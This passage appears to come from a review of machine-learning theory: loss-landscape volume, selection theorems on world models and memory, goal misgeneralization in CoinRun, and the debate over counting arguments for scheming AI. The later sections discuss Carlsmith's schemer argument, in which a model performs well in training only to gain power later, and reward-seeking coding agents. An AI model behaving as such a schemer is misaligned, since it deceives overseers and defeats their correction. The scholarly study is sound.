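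This result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but it does not test whether volume determines where training ends up, because the poisoned network was trained with a different loss. A single region is also only part of the total volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that each good solution can have a small volume as long as there are many of them. For instance, every reordering of a network's hidden units adds another region of the same size.

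### How fast the volume shrinks

A volume depends on the chosen cut-off, so researchers also measure how quickly it shrinks as the cut-off becomes stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a trained network where the loss is at most c above its minimum. As c approaches zero,

V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings can give the same function. If the loss rises as the k-th power of the distance in some direction, the region's width in that direction is proportional to c^(1/k), which adds 1/k to λ. A direction in which the loss doesn't rise adds nothing. For an ordinary bowl in N dimensions, λ is therefore N/2.

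The toy networks for |x| can have different coefficients λ. Network A, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a version of B with a larger constant, 2 − ReLU(x + 2) + 2·ReLU(x), both equal |x| on the training range from −1 to 1. Both have seven weights, counting the biases and the final constant. Each has two directions in weight space that rescale a unit without changing the loss. B has a third free direction, which changes its constant and adjusts the first unit's bias to match. In B's other four directions, the loss rises as the square of the distance moved, so λ = 4/2 = 2. A also has four such directions. Its last direction changes both biases and the constant together, which alters the output only near x = 0. The loss then rises as the cube of the distance, so λ = 4/2 + 1/3 = 7/3.

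| Cut-off c | 10^−2 | 10^−4 | 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c^(7/3), for A | 2.2 × 10^−5 | 4.6 × 10^−10 | 10^−14 |
| c², for B | 10^−4 | 10^−8 | 10^−12 |
| Ratio of B to A | 4.6 | 22 | 100 |

With n examples, a Bayesian learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, so given enough examples from the training range, it would favour the region around B. But A is correct for every input, while B outputs 2 for every input below −2. In this case, choosing by the coefficient would select the network that extrapolates worse.

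The table leaves out constant factors, which can reverse the order at a particular cut-off. For example, a region with volume 0.01·√c is smaller than one with volume c until c drops below 0.0001. This is one reason Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself and not only the exponent.

### What volume leaves out

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can favour one mechanism over another that computes the same function. The squared weights sum to 4 in network A and 12 in network C, so with weight decay A has the lower total loss, even though the two networks make identical predictions.

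Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this kind of preference explains grokking. A network needs larger weights to memorize more examples, while a general circuit needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit once there are enough examples. They predicted, and then observed, that a network that had already generalized would return to memorizing if it trained further on too few examples. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* shows that small weights are not necessary for generalization. Its optimizer, based on Wang–Landau sampling, removes the delay before generalization without constraining the weights, and finds networks that generalize with large weights. Weight decay may still determine which circuit a network learns in ordinary training.

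Without a penalty on large weights, volume can favour a useless function. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, studied training with evenly spread noise, which in the long run produces a Bayesian posterior. In many ReLU networks, a fixed share of weight space turns off a whole layer, so the output is zero for every input. Enlarging the weights leaves these networks at zero but gives most others huge outputs and a huge loss. They proved that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the probability of the zero function approaches 1, and named this "neural heat death". In simulations of a small network without a penalty, the chance of a zero output grew over time even though the loss rose. The theorem shows that claims about volume depend on how the weights are limited, but it doesn't predict that ordinary training will end this way, because SGD's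 noise is not evenly spread.

The starting weights can also have a lasting effect. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different scales. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst average test accuracy across these scales for batches of 128 images.

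| Training method | Difference |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 4.7 |
| Muon (another adaptive method) | 4.0 |
| SGD, standard settings | 0.0 |

When trained using SGD at a low learning rate, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training data at every scale of initial weights, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs made almost no difference. These networks normalize the activity in their layers, which makes the functions they compute largely insensitive to the scale of the weights. Random weights should therefore give nearly the same mixture of functions at every scale, so volume in function space cannot easily explain the drop in test accuracy.

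The standard settings combine a higher learning rate with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, and gave the highest accuracy, 94.2%. Das and colleagues argue that how much the effect of a network's starting scale fades depends on the accumulated strength of such influences, not the number of epochs. For weight decay, this is its strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The difference was still 17.4 points when this quantity was about 0.94, but fell below 1 point when it was about 4.7.

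Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the choice of optimizer also changes how much volume matters. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, which partly evens out how fast the function changes. This could cancel some of the advantage simple functions get from their larger volume, and might explain why Adam often generalizes worse than SGD. But in Das's experiment with a low learning rate, Adam was much less sensitive to the starting scale than SGD.

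### From accuracy to mechanism

None of these volume measurements predicted which of two mechanisms a training run would reach. Pakman's group and Yang's group sorted networks by accuracy, and Scherlis and Belrose measured regions around networks that had already finished training. Das and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so their runs could have stopped depending on the starting scale and still reached different mechanisms.

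Varma and colleagues' prediction came closer, because it concerned a switch between a memorizing circuit and a general one. It relied on the weights each circuit needs, and the two circuits also differ in accuracy on unseen examples. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* makes a prediction about networks that all add correctly. In its simplified network, the starting weights determine which frequency each unit ends up using. That prediction requires the starting weights of a particular run, whereas a volume could at best give the odds of each outcome over many runs.

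To test whether volume predicts which mechanism a network learns, researchers could choose a task where different random seeds lead to different mechanisms, estimate the total volume of each mechanism, and compare the ratio of the volumes with how often training reaches each one. Current estimates are far too imprecise for this. Telling whether one mechanism has twice the volume of another requires an error of less than about 0.3 orders of magnitude. For Pythia 31M, an error of one part in a million in the exponent of the volume changes the estimate by 360 orders of magnitude.

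Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. The probability of starting in this set is almost exactly the chance that training produces that behaviour. To apply this to mechanisms, researchers would again have to define behaviour to include chosen intermediate quantities.

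## What selection theorems fix and what they leave free

Volume arguments are attempts to predict which mechanism training will reach. Selection theorems start from an agent's performance instead, and can establish only what all good performers share. Several recent theorems are exact enough to determine which past situations an agent must distinguish, but not how it stores the difference or what it would do on other tasks.

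### The good regulator theorem

An early example is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied a regulator whose actions, together with the state of a system, produce an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome vary as little as possible. If it sometimes takes different actions in the same state, they must all lead to the same outcome, because otherwise favouring one of them would make the outcome vary less. The regulator can therefore take just one action per state without doing any worse. Conant and Ashby called this simplest version a model of the system, because its action is a function of the system's state. But that function can be constant. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green sloped so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect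 regulator, and counts as a model of the hole's location. Conant and Ashby also admitted that a regulator can be equally successful without being a model, but dismissed such regulators as unnecessarily complex.

Wentworth's post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof shows only that the regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then responded to it. The regulator need not do this internally. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator, including the complex ones. An observer can always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and it may be trivial. For example, a doorstop has only one internal state, which an observer can interpret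 as a constant belief that the door is where it should be.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids such trivial cases by requiring success at goals with many steps. In the paper's setting, the agent sees the full state of its environment, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

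The proof uses goals that make the agent commit in advance to a result. Suppose that pressing a button in a certain state opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent has to press it ten times in that state, and its first action commits it either to the result that the door opens at most k times or to the result that it opens more than k times.

| k | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at most k openings | 15% | 35% | 62% | 85% |
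| Chance of more than k openings | 85% | 65% | 38% | 15% |
| Better commitment | More than k | More than k | At most k | At most k |

An optimal agent switches at k = 7. Any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so someone who observes only these choices can place the true value in that range. Longer goals narrow the range. If the agent achieves every goal of up to n subgoals with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

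|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. Richens and colleagues proved that when goals concern only the next step, an optimal agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered models with a low average error even though the agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

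Later work relaxes the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, although random choices make the estimate less accurate. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) covers partly hidden environments that reset after each episode.

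All these proofs use only the agent's choices, not its internal activity. In the button example, an agent could store eleven separate answers, one for each k from 0 to 10, and never compute 0.7, because the observer gets that number by comparing the answers. Two agents that make the same choices therefore yield the same world model, even if they reach those choices by different steps, as the toy networks A and C do. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. As Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. Even so, only a limit on the agent's size rules out storing a separate answer for each goal.

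The choice of tests also affects what an observer can recover. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) varied the environment instead of the goal. Their agent makes a decision that does not affect its environment, such as assessing a patient's risk. It must choose well after any of a large set of known changes to the environment, without retraining. An observer can mix these changes in varying proportions and find where the best decision switches. In almost all problems of this kind, the switching points determine the causal relations among all the variables that influence the agent's reward. Success at many goals in one unchanged environment reveals less. For example, it does not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

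### Regret, bets and memory

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) derived a conclusion about an agent's internal memory. The agent cannot see the environment's full state and has only its history of observations and actions. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and the set of results that count as success. The agent bets on success or failure before the actions take place.

Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible bet. If V is its chance of winning and V* is the highest possible chance, then

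regret = 1 − V/V* = w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

Here w is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, and m is the distance between the test's probability of success and ½. Suppose a test succeeds 90% of the time and the agent makes the worse bet 10% of the time. It wins 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82% of its bets instead of 90%, so its regret is about 0.09. If the test succeeds half the time, regret is zero however the agent bets, so such a test does not constrain its choice.

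Now suppose that the agent's memory merges two histories that end in the same observation, leaving it in the same internal state after both. A certain test succeeds with probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. The agent has to bet the same way both times. If it bets on success with probability q, its chance of making the worse bet is 1 − q after one history and q after the other, which averages ½ for any q. Nayebi's memory theorem follows:

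average regret ≥ A · 2γ/(1 + 2γ)

A is the share of cases, over random pairs of histories and random tests, in which the memory merges the pair but the test separates it by this margin. With γ = 0.4, an agent whose average regret is 0.02 can merge pairs in this way in at most 4.5% of cases. So inside the agent, the two histories must usually leave different traces wherever all its information about the past has to pass.

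These traces need not contain the probabilities. Nayebi's Proposition 1 uses an environment that starts with the same blank signal whatever its hidden state, then shows either 0 forever or 1 forever. The chance of 0 is 60% in one version and 90% in another. In both versions, the best bet on any test is success if an unbroken run of 0s would pass it, and failure otherwise. An agent can therefore bet perfectly while storing only that 0 is more likely. The two versions have different predictive states (the list of success probabilities for all tests), but an optimal agent's bets do not show which version it is in.

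This ambiguity disappears if the agent instead chooses between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an optimal agent picks a test on 0 over six of the lotteries in the 60% version and over nine in the 90% version. Nayebi proved that with K such lotteries, the average squared error in the recovered probability is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and zero regret, the error is about 0.05 or less.

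Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened under a different action. The example compares two environments, each with two actions and two states, 0 and 1. In the first, a fair coin toss alone determines the next state. In the second, one of the actions reverses the result of the toss. Each action leads to each state half the time in both environments. But had the agent taken the other action, the next state would have been the same in the first environment and the opposite in the second.

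### Four histories and two tests

Nayebi's Corollary 5 gives conditions under which two agents must have the same memory, apart from a relabelling. A small example shows which condition is responsible for this match. A box flashes red or green twice and then goes dark. In one test, the agent presses a left button and bets on whether a bell rings, and in the other, it presses a right button and bets on whether a lamp comes on.

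| Flashes | Chance of bell | Chance of lamp | Best bets | Two-label agent stores | Four-label agent stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.9 | 0.2 | Bell, no lamp | X | 1 |
| Red, green | 0.8 | 0.1 | Bell, no lamp | X | 2 |
| Green, red | 0.2 | 0.9 | No bell, lamp | Y | 3 |
| Green, green | 0.1 | 0.8 | No bell, lamp | Y | 4 |

Both agents always make the best bet, so they have zero regret. If the four histories are equally common, an agent that stored the same label for all of them would have an average regret of 0.41, however it bet. An agent therefore has to remember the first flash to achieve low regret, but it can either remember or forget the second.

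Under Corollary 5, a fixed rule translates either agent's memory into the other's if three conditions hold. First, both agents' regret must approach zero. Second, whenever two histories call for different confident bets, some test in the evaluation must separate them. Third, each memory must be minimal, meaning that it keeps two histories apart only if they call for different confident bets.

With γ = 0.3, the box meets the first two conditions for both agents, but the four-label agent's memory is not minimal. Its labels 1 and 2 both translate into X, but X cannot be translated back because it does not show whether the second flash was red or green. If we require minimality, the four-label agent must merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the two memories then match except for the names of the labels. Without that requirement, an agent that performs well needs at least two labels but can have more.

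*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* combines the same two conditions. Its regulator receives some information, chooses what to store in memory, and is later given a decision to make. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the memory must contain the regulator's full posterior, which is the probability of each state of the system given the early information. If the memory also holds as little information as possible, it contains nothing else. Even then, the theorem doesn't determine how the memory encodes the posterior.

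More demanding tests can require a finer memory. Suppose the agents can choose between the bell test and a lottery with an 85% chance of winning. The bell test is better after two red flashes, and the lottery is better after red then green, so a perfect agent has to distinguish the two sequences. But an agent that always took the bell test would have a regret of only 0.06 after red then green, so requiring low regret puts little pressure on agents to remember which sequence they saw.

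A new test can also distinguish agents that previously performed equally well. Suppose the agents must bet on whether a buzzer will sound, and it usually sounds if the second flash was red and usually stays silent if it was green. The four-label agent has stored the information it needs to bet well, while the two-label agent can only guess.

### What in training would make memory minimal

Minimality has to come from something that acts on the memory itself. Selecting for good performance can't produce it, since the two agents perform equally well, and neither can a bias towards simple functions, since both agents have the same policy.

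*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests penalizing the storage of information. A hard limit on memory would also remove unnecessary distinctions if it were tight enough. One binary unit of memory can hold only two labels, but two units can hold four, and large networks usually have far more units than a single task needs. Braun, Grant and Saxe found that adding idle hidden units makes a network more sensitive to noise in its weights, so training that favours networks robust to this noise might also remove unused information. Weight decay could have a similar effect, but it penalizes the size of the weights and not the number of distinctions, so a network could keep an unnecessary distinction in a weak signal with little penalty.

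The modular-addition networks show that trained networks can be far from minimal. Pairs of numbers with the same sum modulo 59 have the same answer, so a minimal memory would have 59 states, one for each possible sum. The first layers distinguish many more states than that, whether their representations form a disc or a torus, and later layers come closer to the minimum. Whether a network satisfies the minimality condition can depend on which layer researchers treat as its memory.

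### Which predictions survive a change of mechanism

The table sorts predictions about a capable agent by whether they hold for every mechanism that performs equally well on the tests.

| Prediction | Holds for every mechanism? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Memory separates histories that call for opposite confident bets | Yes, except in a share of cases that shrinks with regret | Merging them causes regret |
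| An observer can estimate transition probabilities from the agent's choices | Yes, if it succeeds at goals with many steps | The estimate uses only behaviour |
| Memory contains nothing beyond what the tests require | No | The two-label and four-label agents |
| Memory uses a particular encoding | No | The balanced and stretched linear networks |
| A particular part of the network does the work | No | Attention heads in layer 3 of some Pythia-14M seeds and layer 4 of others |
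| The agent follows a particular algorithm | No | Toy networks A and C |
| The agent behaves in a particular way outside the tests | No | Grammar networks that learned different rules from the same sentences |

A wider range of tests can determine more of the agent's behaviour and raise the minimum information its memory must contain. Networks that give the same output for every possible input can still differ in how they encode that information, where they store it and what algorithm they use, so widening the tests cannot determine these.

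Defenders can reply that these theorems are only about the coarse structure that all good performers share. Nayebi states that what is necessary depends on the tasks, and that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Coarse claims can still be useful because they rule out any agent that does well without remembering what the tests require. Richens and colleagues also propose extracting world models from capable agents to help check whether plans are safe. This would not require finding the model inside the network, and the extracted model would become more accurate as agents got better at long tasks.

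Some of Nayebi's conclusions sound stronger than this. One corollary derives "informational modularity" for tests that fall into separate blocks, but the proof shows only that memory retains the distinctions each block needs, not that the agent has a separate part for each block. In the box example, the bell and lamp could form one block and the buzzer another. If so, an agent could use one unit to store whether the two flashes matched and another to store the second flash. Together the units contain everything needed for all three tests, although neither alone records the first flash.

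Critics can reply that safety arguments often depend on what the theorems leave free. To monitor an agent's plans by reading its internal activity, someone has to know where the plans are and how the network encodes them. Predicting what the agent will do in a new kind of situation also takes more than its record on the old ones. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a summary of Wentworth's programme, warns that real agents may lack the components that a theorem assumes, and treats it as an open question whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. Thobani argues that an internal model must make predictions that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The fact that an observer can calculate probabilities from the agent's choices does not show that the agent has such a model.

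The proposal to extract world models has a related weakness. Richens and colleagues recover an estimate of how the environment works, which may differ from whatever the agent uses to choose its actions. They show that the same method could recover the agent's own model, but they have to assume that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it.

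## Predicting the goals of trained AI by counting possibilities

Selection theorems do not determine what an agent will do in situations outside its tests. In many arguments about AI risk, people try to fill this gap by predicting the system's goal, but several goals can earn the same reward during training and lead to different behaviour afterwards. One well-known argument is based on which kind of goal is more numerous. Critics object that the same counting would predict that neural networks never generalize.

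### The agents that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but it behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward.

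An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

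"Run to the right" is only one description that fits the training levels. Each agent had a policy, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. Agents reached it in 114 cases and kept going right every time, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, a difference that could not be seen in ordinary levels.

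The seed can also determine which substitute an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze game, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents detect the target through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Retraining with a different seed could change the preference.

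Small changes to the training data also had large effects. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere. But in the maze, where the target was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

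*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why including a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one might not always be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. If 2% of levels distinguish the two goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 2% of the available reward, so training that only approximately maximizes average reward can leave that goal in place. Training that minimizes the agent's shortfall on its worst level rules out the wrong goal, provided some training levels distinguish the two. In grid-world tests, methods based on this idea were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

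*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training. It compares agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 new environments.

### Carlsmith's argument

Correct training signals do not remove the ambiguity about which goal an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. According to the paper's lemma, training may produce an agent with the unintended goal whenever the training environment is ambiguous in this way. Counting possibilities is an attempt to estimate the probability of that outcome, which the lemma does not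 give.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the argument for advanced systems that make plans and understand that they are in training. A "schemer" is a system that performs well in training as a means of gaining power later. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It has to value what the designers reward, something closely correlated with it, or the reward itself.
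2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, making staples or spreading happiness, because each gives it the same reason to perform well.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that performing well is a good way to gain power to pursue the goal. Carlsmith considers this uncertain, partly because further training might change the goal even if the AI performs well.

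Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully accept it. The step from 3 to 4 makes sense if training is equally likely to produce each individual model, but training might favour a whole class of models. If there are ten times as many Chinese restaurants as Mexican ones near Bob, we can't infer much about where he ate unless we know which food he prefers. Carlsmith also notes that the space of goals seems infinite, so "count" stands for a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the space.

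Even a huge ratio might not matter much. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the remaining possibilities. Overcoming the ratio would then take only 100 steps, which is very little in a large training run. (Carlsmith invented the ratio for illustration.)

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason why training would avoid it. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled but still finds it persuasive. Taking other arguments into account as well, Carlsmith subjectively estimates a probability of about 25% that baseline training methods would produce a schemer, for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and understands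 its situation.

### The same count predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the counting argument to networks that overfit, which fit the training data but fail on new data, instead of to schemers. More functions overfit than generalize, because a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

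Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training problems perfectly. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalize to new problems.

Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing favours any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes, and Belrose and Pope reject the principle altogether. They apply the same criticism to the hazy version of the counting argument and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

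They also question whether a goal is a separate component that training puts into a network. On their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people use "goal" as a label to summarize the resulting behaviour. If so, two networks that behave identically in every possible situation have the same goal, whatever their mechanisms. It would then be a mistake to count possible goals as if training installed one of them in the network.

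In comments on the post, defenders including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued that the count should cover weight settings, which favour simple functions, or count simpler functions more heavily. In the addition example, suppose that a rule for addition takes up 1,000 bits of a network's weights and that the remaining bits can have any value. The rule then occupies 2^−1,000, or about 10^−301, of all settings. A network that answers at random gets all 992 training problems right with a probability of 1/19,999^992, or about 10^−4,267. By this count, networks that add are vastly more common than networks that fit the training problems by luck, so the corrected count predicts generalization.

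The overfitting example therefore refutes arguments that count functions, but not those that count weight settings. The two cases also differ because a memorizing network must use some of its weights to store each training answer, while a schemer could work out the right answers from its general abilities. More training problems therefore need not make schemers rarer. One commenter who made this point added that such reasoning is far beyond the CoinRun agents.

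Another commenter cited CoinRun as evidence against the corrected argument. A vast number of strange policies would fit training levels in which 2% of the coins are in random places, but the agents learned to go for the coin. This is good evidence that a small amount of data can determine which of two simple goals an agent learns. It is weaker evidence about which goal an agent learns when the possible goals lead to the same behaviour on every training level.

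### How the measure changes the answer

A small example shows what the two sides would need to know. Suppose a model's weights consist of 30 bits. A direct model, which pursues the intended goal for its own sake, needs 10 bits to specify that goal. The other 20 can have any value, so 2^20 settings produce a direct model. A schemer also uses 10 bits for its goal, but all 1,024 values of those bits give a long-term goal that would work. It needs m more bits for the reasoning that connects its goal with doing well in training.

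| What we treat as equally likely | Direct | Schemer | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| Both classes of model | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Every weight setting, m = 12 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 20% |
| Every weight setting, m = 8 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 80% |

When we count weight settings, the odds of a schemer are 2^(10−m) to 1, so a schemer is more likely only if the extra reasoning takes fewer bits (m) than specifying the intended goal (10). The number of possible schemer goals still affects these odds. Any value of the goal bits will do for a schemer, so it effectively needs no bits to specify its goal, which is why one commenter called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin.

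Carlsmith's discussion of simplicity suggests that this saving is small. A model with a trillion parameters probably needs at most about a million of them to represent a concept such as honesty. A schemer has to understand the same concepts to do well in training, so it saves only the parameters needed to use the concept as a goal. Carlsmith guesses that a schemer loses more from the extra reasoning than it gains from a simpler goal, but mainly because the reasoning takes time, which a count of bits does not include. Nobody has measured this loss or gain in a real network, and current estimates of volume in weight space are much too imprecise to do so. Even defenders of the corrected argument conceded that the parameter space is too poorly understood for an actual count.

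*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. All three methods are "uniform", so the question has no answer until we specify how the chord is produced.

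A commenter objected that human-friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of the space under almost any measure not deliberately chosen to favour them. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing share would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The example shows that selection can produce outcomes that make up a small share of the possibilities, but not that AI training selects for friendly goals.

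### Selection and priors together

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats counting as one consideration among several. It describes an AI in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern to the extent that the actions it leads to earn reward. The post calls everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely a prior, and compares combining this prior with the effect of reward to Bayesian inference.

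The post's example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a second model that rates its work. Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

| Motivation | What it aims for | Expected behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or continued influence over the AI's behaviour | Probably keeps doing whatever is rewarded |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that such influence would serve | Seeks long-term power |
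| Kludge | A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble training |

The motivation the developers intended may not be on this list. If some of the tests contain mistakes, an agent that writes the code its developers want will get less reward than one that passes the faulty tests. This counts against the intended motivation but does not rule it out, because real training stops well short of the maximum reward.

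When several motivations earn equal reward, selection doesn't determine which one a model ends up with, so the outcome depends on priors. A counting prior favours schemers over fitness-seekers, because many different long-term goals can lead to scheming. A speed prior favours fitness-seekers over schemers, and kludges over both, because narrow habits need less reasoning. Imitation of human text in the first stage of training may favour the intended motivation. The post does not put numbers on these priors, so it organizes the disagreement between Carlsmith on one side and Belrose and Pope on the other but does not resolve it.

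*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to study when selection during training overcomes a low prior probability. An agent can learn a separate habit for each training environment, or it can learn to reason about reward, which helps in all of them. In the model, reward-seeking wins if the environments are diverse enough, even when it starts out very unlikely. Each tenfold reduction in its prior probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor. A comment on the paper points out that this result depends on whether what the agent learns in one environment transfers to the others.

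The comparison with Bayesian inference can fail when two strategies earn the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution an agent learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. A common training rule shows how this happens. The rule changes the score of strategy i at a rate of

p_i · (r_i − r̄)

where p_i is the probability of choosing the strategy, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. A higher score makes the strategy more likely. Suppose that an agent initially uses strategy 1 in 20% of attempts and strategy 2 in 10%, both with a reward of 1, and that the remaining 70% of attempts earn nothing. Bayesian updating would keep the two successful strategies at 2 to 1. Under the training rule, strategy 1's score rises faster because the agent tries it more often. By the time failures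 have fallen to 1%, the agent uses strategy 1 in about 92% of attempts and strategy 2 in about 7%. If the two strategies came from different motivations, a modest difference at the start would have largely decided between them, although the reward never did.

The behavioural selection model is of little use if such path dependence is strong, as its author acknowledges. It also defines motivations by how they help predict behaviour, so a motivation need not correspond to a part of the network. Two networks that compute the same function by different steps would therefore have the same motivation. The author's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model leaves out the effects of AI systems reflecting on their own aims or influencing one another after training, and that reflection might be the main cause of their motivations.
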